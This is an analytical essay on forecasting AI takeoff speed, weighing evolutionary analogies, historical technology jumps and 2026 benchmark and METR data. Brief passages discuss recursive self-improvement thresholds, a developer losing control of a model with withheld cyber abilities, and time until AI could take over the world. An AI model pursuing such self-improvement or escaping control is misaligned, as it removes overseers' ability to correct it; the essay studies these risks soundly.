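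The weakest part of this argument is its distinction between learning and what has been learned. Byrnes wrote when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, and he acknowledged that it did a sort of learning as it processed a text. He thought human-level AI would need a different kind, in which it kept updating its knowledge as it worked. Language models have since become much better at solving long problems by writing out their reasoning and building on it, without any change to the numbers set in training. Gradient descent has therefore produced something closer to a learner than he expected, though nobody has shown that this is enough for human-level AI.

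*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes and rejects a related worry, that training might create an inner process that improves much faster than training itself, as human culture outpaced natural selection. Pope argues that developers could repeat the human jump by the same mechanism only if they deliberately built such a process, gave it billions of times as much optimization power as the training around it, and let it run without supervision. The requirement that developers build the process deliberately seems too strong, since they reward models for solving hard problems but don't choose how the models solve them. The requirement about optimization power is harder to dismiss, since models keep little of what they work out while in use.

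Even if Byrnes is right that people will design the learning algorithm, progress may not be smooth. He expects people to invent better learning algorithms than the ones behind today's language models, and one of those could cause a jump. His argument is about how people will build human-level AI, not how fast takeoff will be.

### Ho's fourteen comparisons

Anson Ho surveyed the arguments that connect evolution with AI takeoff and found that they usually have the same form. Evolution has some property, AI development is similar enough to evolution, and so an AI takeoff will probably have that property too. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that the two processes are similar enough. Ho listed seven possible similarities and seven possible differences, and rated his confidence in each classification from one to five. These ratings don't measure how much each similarity or difference matters.

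Ho gave his only rating of five to the differences that could make AI improve faster than brains did. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, while a human child has to learn almost everything again. Electronic signals travel millions of times as fast as nerve impulses, and a model doesn't have to fit inside a skull. An AI might also rewrite its own code. So even if AI development is unlike evolution, that alone isn't evidence for a slow takeoff. Someone who rejects the evolutionary argument because the two processes differ still has to explain why these differences won't matter.

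Ho gave a four to both the difference in selection target and the similarity that matters most to Yudkowsky's argument, that both processes may have thresholds. Biologists know of traits with thresholds. For example, guinea pigs can differ in their number of toes because a small difference pushes some underlying variable past a critical value. But an extra toe is a very small change compared with the difference between an ape and a civilization. Ho was unsure how strong such effects are over long stretches of evolution, and saw no obvious reason to expect them in AI.

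Ho gave his lowest score, a one, to the order in which abilities appear. Language came late in the human lineage, whereas developers trained AI systems on language early. Ho doubted that we could learn much from the order. It seems more important than he thought if language is what let humans accumulate culture, because language models would then already have the ability that supposedly caused the human jump while still lacking others that every ape has, such as skilled control of a body.

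Some of the differences looked weak even when Ho compiled the list. One is that AI developers lack labeled data (examples that people have marked with the right answer), whereas animals can always learn from their surroundings. But language models learn mostly from unlabeled text. Another is that the brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than it takes to train a large model. As Ho notes, training may be the wrong comparison for a working brain, and running a trained model takes much less energy than training it.

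Ho concluded that evolution is useful as long as people treat it as an analogy. He didn't think any of the arguments were rigorous enough to be a reference-class forecast, and he trusted them more as evidence that something was plausible than as a source of numbers. That seems right, because a forecaster can learn from an analogy that a threshold in intelligence is possible and where to look for one, but a forecast also requires an estimate of how often such things happen.

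### One success, seen by the winners

We know of only one species that has developed advanced technology, and one case is very little evidence of how often this happens. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from very few trials. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If we count only the one lineage that reached human-level intelligence, and treat its sudden rise as a success, the rule puts the chance of another sudden rise at 67%. If we also count ten lineages of clever animals, such as elephants and crows, that never had such a rise, the chance falls to 15%. The two estimates rest on the same fossils and differ only in which lineages count as trials.

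Human evolution is also a case that we were bound to observe. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it requires so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. Any species able to ask which is true will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so that observation alone doesn't seem to answer the question. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for an observer to exist also limit what the observer can see.

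Philosophers disagree about how to correct for such effects. Shulman and Bostrom explain two leading approaches with a thought experiment about a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from the people who actually exist. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1% chance if it landed tails. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at the room number, and the two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

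The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favors the possibility that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence doesn't help us decide how easily intelligence evolves, so we have to look for evidence that the selection effect didn't guarantee we would find.

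One source of evidence is animals outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, can bend wire into a hook to reach food. Humans could have evolved to observe this even if neither animal had become clever, so the path from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals is probably not extremely hard. In slides on the same subject, Shulman points out that other parts of the path to human intelligence might still be extremely hard. Human intelligence could be a hard step up from the level of a chimpanzee or a crow, or the wormlike ancestor could have had an unusually lucky brain design that was easy to extend.

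The timing of evolutionary steps is another source of evidence. Imagine people have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Some locks would normally take an hour, some a hundred hours and some a million years. Among those who succeed, each lock took about the same time on average, because anyone who was slow at any of them ran out of time. Evolution on Earth has a similar deadline, since the sun will make the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years. In this model, the very unlikely steps toward intelligence should be spread out over the history of life.

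Two hard steps are unlikely to fall close together. If there were seven, and the seventh has just happened, the chance that any of the other six happened in the past six million years is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there has almost certainly been at most one hard step since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

This limit allows for the single decisive change that a sudden takeoff in intelligence would require, but it isn't evidence that one occurred. A hard step is one that takes a very long time to happen, whatever the size of its effects. A rare mutation might have started a slow accumulation of culture, for example, while a common one might have pushed brains over a threshold. Observation selection hides how much luck evolution needed, but archaeologists can still measure how fast skulls grew and tools improved afterwards by dating them directly. Observation selection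 therefore matters more for estimating how hard intelligence is to produce, and perhaps how soon AI developers will produce it, than for estimating how abruptly its effects appear.

A selection effect may also explain why we have no second case to study. Humans have spread into nearly every place where another toolmaking species might have developed, and all the other hominins are extinct. If the first technological species on a planet usually prevents a second from evolving, most such species will be the only one on their planet even if intelligence evolves easily.

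### Jumps in other technologies

AI is a technology, so other technologies are an obvious alternative to apes as a reference class. The largest collection of cases is a survey by AI Impacts (2019), which started with about ninety suggestions of abrupt change, many of them from the public. The survey measures the size of a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. In the 38 trends they examined, the researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were at least a century. Only 14 of those 39 clearly broke with a well-established trend.

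*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that produced those 14 jumps. The oldest is the construction of the Pyramid of Djoser, which stood 62.5 meters tall when the previous record was about 13 meters. The others are the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the German gun that shelled Paris in 1918, intercontinental missiles, and a material that superconducts at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

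The survey offers several base rates for large, clear jumps:

| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one at some point | 32% |
| Share of all progress that came in such jumps | 14% |
| New data points that were such a jump | 1.4% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |

A forecaster might start with a 32% chance that AI will ever see such a jump, and about a 1% chance that it will see one in the next ten years. Both figures are too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate survey that found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It supposes that perhaps a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the rate 8%.

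Grace found that jumps were more common than she had expected, though still fairly rare. They were especially common in features that weren't the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, against 0.7 for the other 22. This somewhat supports the idea that progress is smoother in whatever people are mainly trying to improve. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and errors in an image-recognition contest, had no jumps, but Grace says two is too few to show that AI is different.

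Progress after a jump also varied. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconductors improved by about 0.4 degrees a year before their jump and nearly 6 degrees a year afterwards. But after the great Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years. A takeoff forecaster needs to know whether a jump in AI would start a period of faster progress or be an isolated event.

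Commenters on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* disagree about even the clearest jump in the survey, nuclear weapons. One argues that people are wrong to attribute the suddenness entirely to the physics of the chain reaction, because scaling up uranium and plutonium production was part of the necessary progress. Another replies that people shouldn't explain away a historical jump by picking the time window and measure that suit their story. Both have a point, since the factories took years to build, but the energy released per kilogram of explosive still rose by a factor of more than a thousand in 1945.

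Past changes in economic growth are another, much more dramatic reference class. By Hanson's figures, growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and then about 140-fold with industry. A similar speedup today would shorten the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between three and six weeks. But this class has only two well-described transitions, and the estimate for the older one depends on Ice Age population figures that are little better than guesses. It also describes whole economies, so it doesn't show that a single AI project could get far ahead of everyone else.

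### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he says that if he had to choose a class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the origin of human design. On that comparison, anyone who expects things to continue much as before will look absurdly conservative. The post also quotes a warning that people will make excuses for treating the next great change as an exception to the usual pattern, as they once did for internet companies.

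The outside view, in the original sense, means predicting a case from the record of similar cases rather than from its own details. It works well for ordinary projects. Someone estimating how long Christmas shopping will take should probably look at how long it took in previous years rather than at this year's plan. Yudkowsky accepts this, but points out that the shopping was much the same in each previous year and is just as similar this year. When a new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other, he calls the comparison an analogy, not an outside view.

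His own class fails that test, because a computer program differs from a living cell at least as much as a cell differs from an engineer. The rise of humans fails too, since a class with one member can't show how much its members vary. AI Impacts' survey probably passes, but only because a pyramid, a telegraph cable and a superconductor have so little in common that almost any technology would fit. A class that varied can provide a rough starting point, but it isn't much help in predicting AI in particular.

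A commenter on the same post complains that people search selectively for a reference class that supports what they already believe. For example, one could plot how much more peaceful encounters between societies have become as technology advanced, and conclude that aliens would be extremely peaceful. The commenter asks why someone who reasons this way about AI wouldn't do the same for aliens.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks the term "outside view" has become too vague to be useful. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists the methods he has heard people call by that name in hundreds of conversations, including calculating how often similar events have happened, extending a trend, and combining the results of several methods. He later added analogy to the list. He wants people to drop the term and name the method they are using. There is good evidence that people make better predictions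 when they consult a long record of similar cases, but that evidence doesn't support a comparison with human evolution, which is a single case.

Under that rule, the argument from human evolution would have to be presented as an analogy, and it would be only as strong as the proposed mechanism. Grace's account of the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic gives an example of a well-understood mechanism. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But airplanes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as ships. Gradual gains in speed didn't affect the record until gradual gains in range made the crossing possible, so they appeared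 in the record as a single jump.

Intercontinental missiles followed a similar pattern. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so had to be much faster than any airplane. Grace thinks that someone who had watched rockets improve faster than airplanes could have predicted the jump. That person would have needed measurements of rocket speed and range but no reference class.

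## Does AI progress look continuous by the same tests?

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set records on two very different measures of AI ability. One result was close to the earlier trend, but the other looked like a jump.

The first measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), and Epoch AI uses at least four results for each model. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8 in one edition of Epoch's table and 126.2 in a later one. Epoch gave Astra 167.

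Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the previous record of 162.5 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have gained 3.3 points in the 12 weeks between Fable 5 and Astra. It gained 4.5, so Astra is about a month ahead of the trend. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so a lead of that size is well within the uncertainty.

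The second measure is ARC-AGI-3, which requires an AI system to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation published the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra "a meaningful step change" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

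### Pass marks and averages

A test that counts only complete successes can turn steady improvement into a leap. Suppose a game takes 50 correct decisions in a row, and developers keep halving the rate at which their system makes mistakes:

| Mistakes per 100 decisions | Games completed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 2.5 | 28% |
| 1.25 | 53% |
| 0.625 | 73% |

The system improves by the same factor each time, but its score barely changes at first and then climbs past half in two steps. ARC Prize's scores are more complicated, because they also depend on how many moves a system needs, but they could rise suddenly for the same reason.

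The ARC-AGI-3 record looks smoother if one treats the scores as chances of success and converts them to odds. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at about 30% in late July. The odds were roughly 1 to 200 in March, 3 to 7 in July and 5 to 3 in September, so they tripled about once a month over both intervals. Three points can't establish a trend, and the test didn't exist before March, so nobody can say whether the odds had been tripling for years or had just begun to rise. For the same reason, the leap can't count as a robust discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a well-established earlier trend.

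Astra also scored 99.9% on the same test on the same day. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the higher score to a setup that kept Astra's reasoning from one move to the next, whereas the standard setup removes it after every move. This is the closest example in the recent record to Yudkowsky's missing gear, since one small addition cut Astra's failures from a third of the test to almost none. But the addition mattered so much because these games depend on remembering what one has tried, whereas a threshold in general intelligence would have to raise performance on most kinds of task at once.

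On tests closer to paid work, Astra's gains were ordinary. It scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

An average has the opposite fault of hiding a large change in a single skill. If the score on one of 40 equally weighted tests rose from 0% to 60% while the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 1.5 points. Epoch's statistical method is more elaborate than an average, but any broad index has this fault. OpenAI describes Astra as "a significant jump in cyber capabilities", but someone reading only the index would not see such a jump, or which skills lag. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and found that AI systems struggle to learn from their own earlier attempts at it.

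People can therefore cite ARC-AGI-3 as evidence for a sudden takeoff or the index as evidence for a continuous one. The index is probably the better guide to takeoff, because the argument from human evolution is about general power over the world. But if a single skill were enough to cause a takeoff, the index could miss it.

### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with more intuitive units. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each task takes them. They then fit a curve relating each AI model's success rate to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Task length here indicates how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it.

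The 50% success threshold is also a pass mark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model, released in November 2025, had a record horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, its horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Fitting a METR-style curve through those two values gives a 90% horizon of around seven minutes. Whether Opus 4.5 was an advance on this measure therefore depends on the success rate a user needs.

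METR used to estimate that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. In January 2026, with a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or 17-fold growth a year. Later estimates by other groups are nearer four months, or eightfold a year. All the newer estimates imply that growth sped up, but they differ on how much.

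The longest time horizons are unreliable because there are too few long tasks to measure them well. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that the model often fails. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Once a model completes most of those, its 50% point depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data, and small modeling choices can change the estimate a great deal. METR corrected one such choice in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

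METR now warns that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview measured at least 16 hours in spring 2026. A model with a true horizon of 200 hours might get the same result, so the series can't show whether progress since then has continued, slowed or jumped.

### Counting by release, by year and by decade

The interval matters as much for AI as it did for the human population. Measured release by release in Epoch's table, AI progress looks like a series of mostly small steps. The largest single rise in the record score was 6.6 points, in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-mini was one of the first reasoning models, which write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Most other rises were under three points.

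An annual count gives a rougher picture, which also depends on the month. The table shows the record on two dates each year.

| Date | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 126.2 | 126.5 | 142.7 | 158.6 |
| 3 September | 126.2 | 130.0 | 150.0 | 167 |

The March counts show a gain of 0.3 points followed by two gains of about 16, a 50-fold acceleration. The September counts show gains of 4, 20 and 17, about a fivefold acceleration. Most of the difference arises because GPT-4 held the record for nearly a year, until just before the second March count. Both rows use the same models, and neither acceleration is the one Epoch finds when it fits a line to all the releases.

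Measured once a decade, AI progress would look like a leap even if it were steady. If METR's time horizons had doubled every seven months for ten years, they would have grown about 145,000-fold. Two readings ten years apart would show that ratio but not the steady growth behind it, much as comparing a chimpanzee with a human doesn't show the intermediate stages. The index doesn't yet cover a decade, since Epoch AI has extended it back only to December 2021 and warns against relying on values from before 2023.

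### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI has described the change of pace in two ways. In one analysis, it found that the record score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. In the other analysis, it found that reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year since they appeared, and other models by 6.

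Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the index, METR's horizons, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

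WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not focused on in training. The three measures that sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have worked hardest. This counts somewhat against Christiano's view that progress is smoothest in whatever people are trying to improve. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so an acceleration on it would have been hard to detect.

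The earlier tests for a discontinuity give these results for 2024:

| Test | AI record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten years of progress at once | o1-mini was about 7 months ahead of the old trend | No discontinuity |
| Extrapolation of past progress | The index rose 39 points from April 2024 to September 2026, against 19 on the old trend | Forecast too low by half |
| A slow doubling before a fast one | METR's doubling time fell from 7 months to between 3 and 4 | No discontinuity |
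| The same test with world output | Output has not doubled in four years or in one | No result yet |

The first result means less than it seems to, because at 8 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 80 points, almost twice the distance from GPT-4 to Astra. A young, fast-changing field could transform without ever crossing AI Impacts' threshold. Even if we extrapolated the old trend from April 2024 until Astra, AI would be only two and a half years ahead of it.

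Extrapolation is the most informative test. It failed in 2024, when the old trend predicted half of the progress that followed, and then it worked again. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro held the record at the end of 2025 with 155.1. At 15 points a year, the record would have reached 166 by the date of Astra's release, and the actual record that day was 167. Forecasts based on judgment did less well. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering in 2026 already felt "much too conservative" a month after she made them.

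The doubling test applies only to quantities with a real zero. METR's time horizons have one, and their doubling time fell by a factor of at most about 2.4, which is within the factor of four that the test allows. The test doesn't apply to Epoch's index, because Epoch chose where to put the zero and so a doubling of the index has no real meaning.

So the 2024 acceleration was a bend in the trend, with a small jump at the start. It was much milder than the acceleration at the start of farming, when the human population doubled in 1/21 of the time the previous doubling had taken.

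### Behind the public record

All these figures describe models that a company has released or at least shown to outsiders. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's report, published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far of a second acceleration.

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index. METR found that its models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that the released models alone fit another story, in which Mythos was a single step and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models rule that story out, in his view. They include three that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to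 speed up its own development?*

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered that number very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees' estimates were far higher, at up to 12 times their normal productivity with the newest model. METR treated these as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

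Some of the acceleration may also come from one company catching up. In Epoch's table, Anthropic's released models gained about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then to June 2026. Anthropic started the second period three points behind the record and ended it in the lead, while the record rose by about 18 points a year over the same period. These rates depend on which models one picks as end points.

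Outsiders can't check most of this. Globaia notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is "hard to say exactly how much".

If METR is right, the rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and again in 2025 and 2026. Both changes would pass the doubling test. Two such speedups in three years look more like a continuing acceleration than a single break. Christiano expects this kind of acceleration as AI gradually becomes more helpful to AI research.

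### How much of it do people use?

The share of US firms that reported using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, according to a Census Bureau survey that asked the same question both times. Over those eight months, the highest score on Epoch's index rose from 153 to 162, close to its usual pace.

The sizes of the two measures can't be compared, because one is a percentage that can't exceed 100 and the other has no fixed limits. The index follows the best model anywhere, even if it is expensive or few people have access to it. The survey counts a firm once whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or AI writes all its software, so a firm that moved from the first to the second between the two surveys would not change the figure. The share of firms using AI could therefore grow slowly while what they get from it grows fast. Two readings are also too few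 to show whether adoption is speeding up.

Developers also withhold some abilities. OpenAI restricts Astra's most dangerous cyber capabilities to a small group of vetted users, and it abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A survey of firms would miss such abilities because firms can't buy them. This gap between having an ability and using it has a different cause from the long wait for farming, because the developer knows about the ability and has chosen to withhold it. Its effects could therefore appear abruptly, without any new discovery, if the developer changes its mind or loses control of the model.

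A higher score doesn't guarantee a more useful model either. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* found that most user feedback was negative, because the model often failed to work out what users wanted. Christiano's prediction is about usefulness, which benchmarks measure only roughly.

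### Measuring takeoff by its effects

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra argues for judging takeoff by what happens outside AI companies. She says the usual definition, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, depends on two terms that are hard to define. She proposes measuring how much physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, advances in each calendar year, counted in years of progress at the pace of the last 20 years or so.

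This applies AI Impacts' unit to technology as a whole. If physical technology advanced by ten years in each calendar year, a country with a six-month lead in AI would gain five years of technology on its rivals. The same lead would put it two centuries ahead only if technology advanced by 400 years in each calendar year.

Cotra uses the yardstick to separate three forecasts of what happens if AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by 2028. In the fast view, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or days. In the slow view, AI also has to automate the factories and laboratories behind it, so unusual progress in physical technology appears before the automation of science is complete, and the transformation takes years. Many skeptics expect research to speed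 up only modestly or not at all. Cotra thinks this disagreement explains why people who now expect human-level AI equally soon still differ so much about the danger.

In the fast view, neither this yardstick nor world output would give any warning. A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* expects that if AI improves through software alone, output won't grow by, say, 25% a year until AI is far beyond human ability. He would rather measure the time from AI that triples a laboratory's research labor to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. Another would measure the time from when senior officials become aware of the issue until AI systems could take over the world, because governments would have to act in that period.

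Measures of ability give earlier warning, and measures of effects are harder to argue with afterwards. A forecaster needs both.

### What would count for or against each forecast?

The record so far fits Christiano's forecast fairly well. Broad measures have followed upward-curving trends, scores on tests of practical work have risen by modest amounts, and no developer has left the others far behind. In July 2026, the best model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 157 on Epoch's index, a level OpenAI had reached about four months earlier. But Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts differ least for this period, because Yudkowsky places the important threshold above today's systems.

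Progress below a threshold can't refute a claim about what happens above it. Suppose each improvement to an AI system leads, on average, to *r* further improvements, because the better system helps with research. If *r* is below 1, one improvement by human researchers leads to 1/(1 − *r*) improvements in total, counting the first. That is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 4 when it is 0.75 and 10 when it is 0.9. At 1 and above, the chain of improvements can continue without human help until something else stops it. Every measurement with *r* below 1 would show a large but finite benefit from AI, and none would directly show what happens at 1. Another commenter on the same post says there may be a straight line "until some threshold is hit".

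Smooth progress can still count against a threshold if somebody says in advance where it might be. Suppose someone gives even odds that a threshold exists and thinks it equally likely to lie at any of ten levels of ability. If AI passes five of those levels smoothly, their probability of a threshold should fall from 50% to 33%. It should not change if they had always placed the threshold at the top level. Yudkowsky has not given a precise location, which makes his view hard to test before AI reaches such a threshold.

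The example with *r* also suggests watching whether the benefit from AI grows before the threshold. People outside the laboratory could notice this growth if *r* rises slowly, but not if one change to a model takes *r* from 0.5 to above 1. METR's finding of a doubled pace is compatible with either path, and with a benefit that stops growing.

Several future observations would favor one forecast over the other:

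| Observation | Forecast it favors |
|---|---|
| World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | Christiano's |
| Physical technology speeds up while humans still do much of the research | Christiano's |
| AI takes over nearly all AI research, and progress speeds up for years without a break | Christiano's |
| One training run or small design change adds several years of progress on most kinds of task | Yudkowsky's |
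| One project gains a lead of years within weeks, although its rivals have similar resources | Yudkowsky's |
| AI transforms physical technology while world output is still on its old path | Yudkowsky's |

Some observations would do little to distinguish the two forecasts because they are likely under both: a leap on one new benchmark, a slow rise in the share of firms that use AI, and a faster pace of research inside AI companies. Benchmark scores can leap even when the underlying improvement is steady, because pass marks hide progress until a model reaches them. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That threshold is a level in OpenAI's safety policy, and meeting it doesn't show that self-improvement has begun to sustain itself.

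The two observations about a single project would appear first in data that companies keep private. Someone with METR's access could compare each unreleased model with the trend of its predecessors and report any that was more than, say, two years ahead. METR reported a faster trend in Anthropic's data and no jump of that size, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.
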